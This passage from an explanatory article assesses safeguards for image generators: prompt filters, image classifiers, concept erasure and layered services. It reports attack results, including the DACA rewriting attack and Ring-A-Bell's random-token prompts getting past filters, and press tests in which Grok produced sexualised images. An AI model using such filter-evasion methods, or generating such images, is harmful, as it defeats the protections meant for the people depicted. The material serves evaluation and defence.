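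As a prompt filter, GPT-4o catches the most harmful requests, but it also flags more than half of the harmless ones, which would make the service unusable. Giving it a few examples first reduced that share to 28.69 per cent, which is still far too high. When GPT-4o filtered images instead of prompts, it caught nearly as much harmful content, with a false positive rate of only 2.90 per cent.

One reason may be that a prompt's toxicity is a poor predictor of whether the picture will be unsafe. In the NSFW evaluation, every prompt in a collection from the message board 4chan scored as highly toxic, but only 23 per cent of the resulting pictures were unsafe. Another collection had 30 prompts with milder wording on average, and 76 per cent of its pictures were unsafe. Many of the 4chan prompts were opinions, which gave the generator little to draw.

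Prompt filters were especially poor at catching requests for copyrighted content. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 5.1 per cent of them and Google's 30.0 per cent, though GPT-4o caught 88.2 per cent. A general moderation tool has no particular reason to object to a cartoon character. Erasure may be a better fit here, because the developer can name the character or the artist to remove. (The operator of a service could also put those names on a word list, which would stop only the people who use them.)

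Jin and colleagues also relabelled all of I2P, which many erasure studies rely on. They judged 36.3 per cent of its prompts harmless or irrelevant to image safety, and put another 35.1 per cent under copyright, a category missing from the original labels. A low failure rate on I2P may therefore be partly due to prompts that don't describe anything forbidden. This affects raw rates more than erasure proportions, which count only cases in which the original model produced a forbidden picture.

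### Several layers in a hosted service

A hosted service can use several safeguards at once. Jin and colleagues built such a system with GPT-4o-mini as the prompt filter and Multihead Detector as the image classifier. They then tried five attacks on 400 harmful prompts. An attack counted as successful only if it got past both safeguards and produced an image that GPT-4o judged harmful.

DACA, an attack that uses a language model to rewrite requests, got 57 per cent of its prompts through both filters when Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the generator. Only 8.25 per cent of its prompts produced a harmful picture, and human reviewers confirmed 8.00 per cent. The rewriting had made most of the prompts harmless, so counting every prompt that got through as a success would have overstated the danger about sevenfold.

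Only 2 of Ring-A-Bell's 400 prompts (0.5 per cent) got through, and people judged neither result harmful. Yet in its developers' tests, the same attack had brought back nudity in more than a third of the images from a model erased with ESD. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the random tokens in Ring-A-Bell's prompts, which a language model can easily spot. A prompt filter can therefore compensate for one of erasure's main weaknesses. It is unknown whether erasure would stop the fluent prompts that pass the filter, because the main experiments included no erased models.

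Testing a layered service from outside says very little about any single layer. In an invented example, one company's prompt filter misses 16 per cent of harmful requests, its erased generator draws the concept for 20 per cent of those, and its image classifier misses 46 per cent of the pictures. The share of harmful requests that succeed is

$$0.16\times0.20\times0.46\approx0.015$$

Another company's prompt filter misses half of the harmful requests. The company has no image classifier, but its generator draws the concept for only 3 per cent of the requests that reach it, so the share of harmful requests that produce the concept is 0.50 × 0.03 = 0.015. A tester measures the same 1.5 per cent failure rate for both companies, although the first company's erasure is almost seven times as likely to fail. RISE's confirmed success rates of 3 to 13 per cent on three commercial services likewise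 don't show how often each safeguard failed.

Developers' own documents describe at least some of the layers of protection. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes classifiers that block unacceptable requests before generation begins, others that block unacceptable uploaded pictures, and a final check of the generated image before the user sees it.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes additions to the same safeguards for more capable models. OpenAI also uses safety classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive material in the training data. The classifiers and data filtering would work the same way whether or not the generator's weights had been edited, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI uses concept erasure. OpenAI has since published a card for Images 2.6 on its *Deployment safety* page.

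Journalists have tested commercial products by hand. In January 2026, Reuters tested Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, and reported that it produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in a first round and 29 of 43 in a second. The fall from 82 to 67 per cent could be due to chance with so few prompts. In June 2026, the BBC reported on tests of ChatGPT by Mindgard, an AI security company.

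Tests like these can show that a company failed to enforce its policy, which is what matters most to the people in the pictures. They don't measure erasure, because they neither establish that the company erased anything nor compare the generator with an unedited version. When a service generates a forbidden picture, every layer that should have stopped it has failed. A refusal shows that at least one layer worked, but the tester doesn't learn what the generator would have produced.

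Some policies also forbid things that erasure couldn't target even in principle. Whether a picture of someone in a swimsuit is acceptable can depend on whether that person agreed to it, and consent isn't visible in the picture. Erasing swimsuits from the model would also affect people who wanted a picture of themselves on holiday. A service has to enforce a rule about consent using the request, the uploaded photograph and what it knows about the user.
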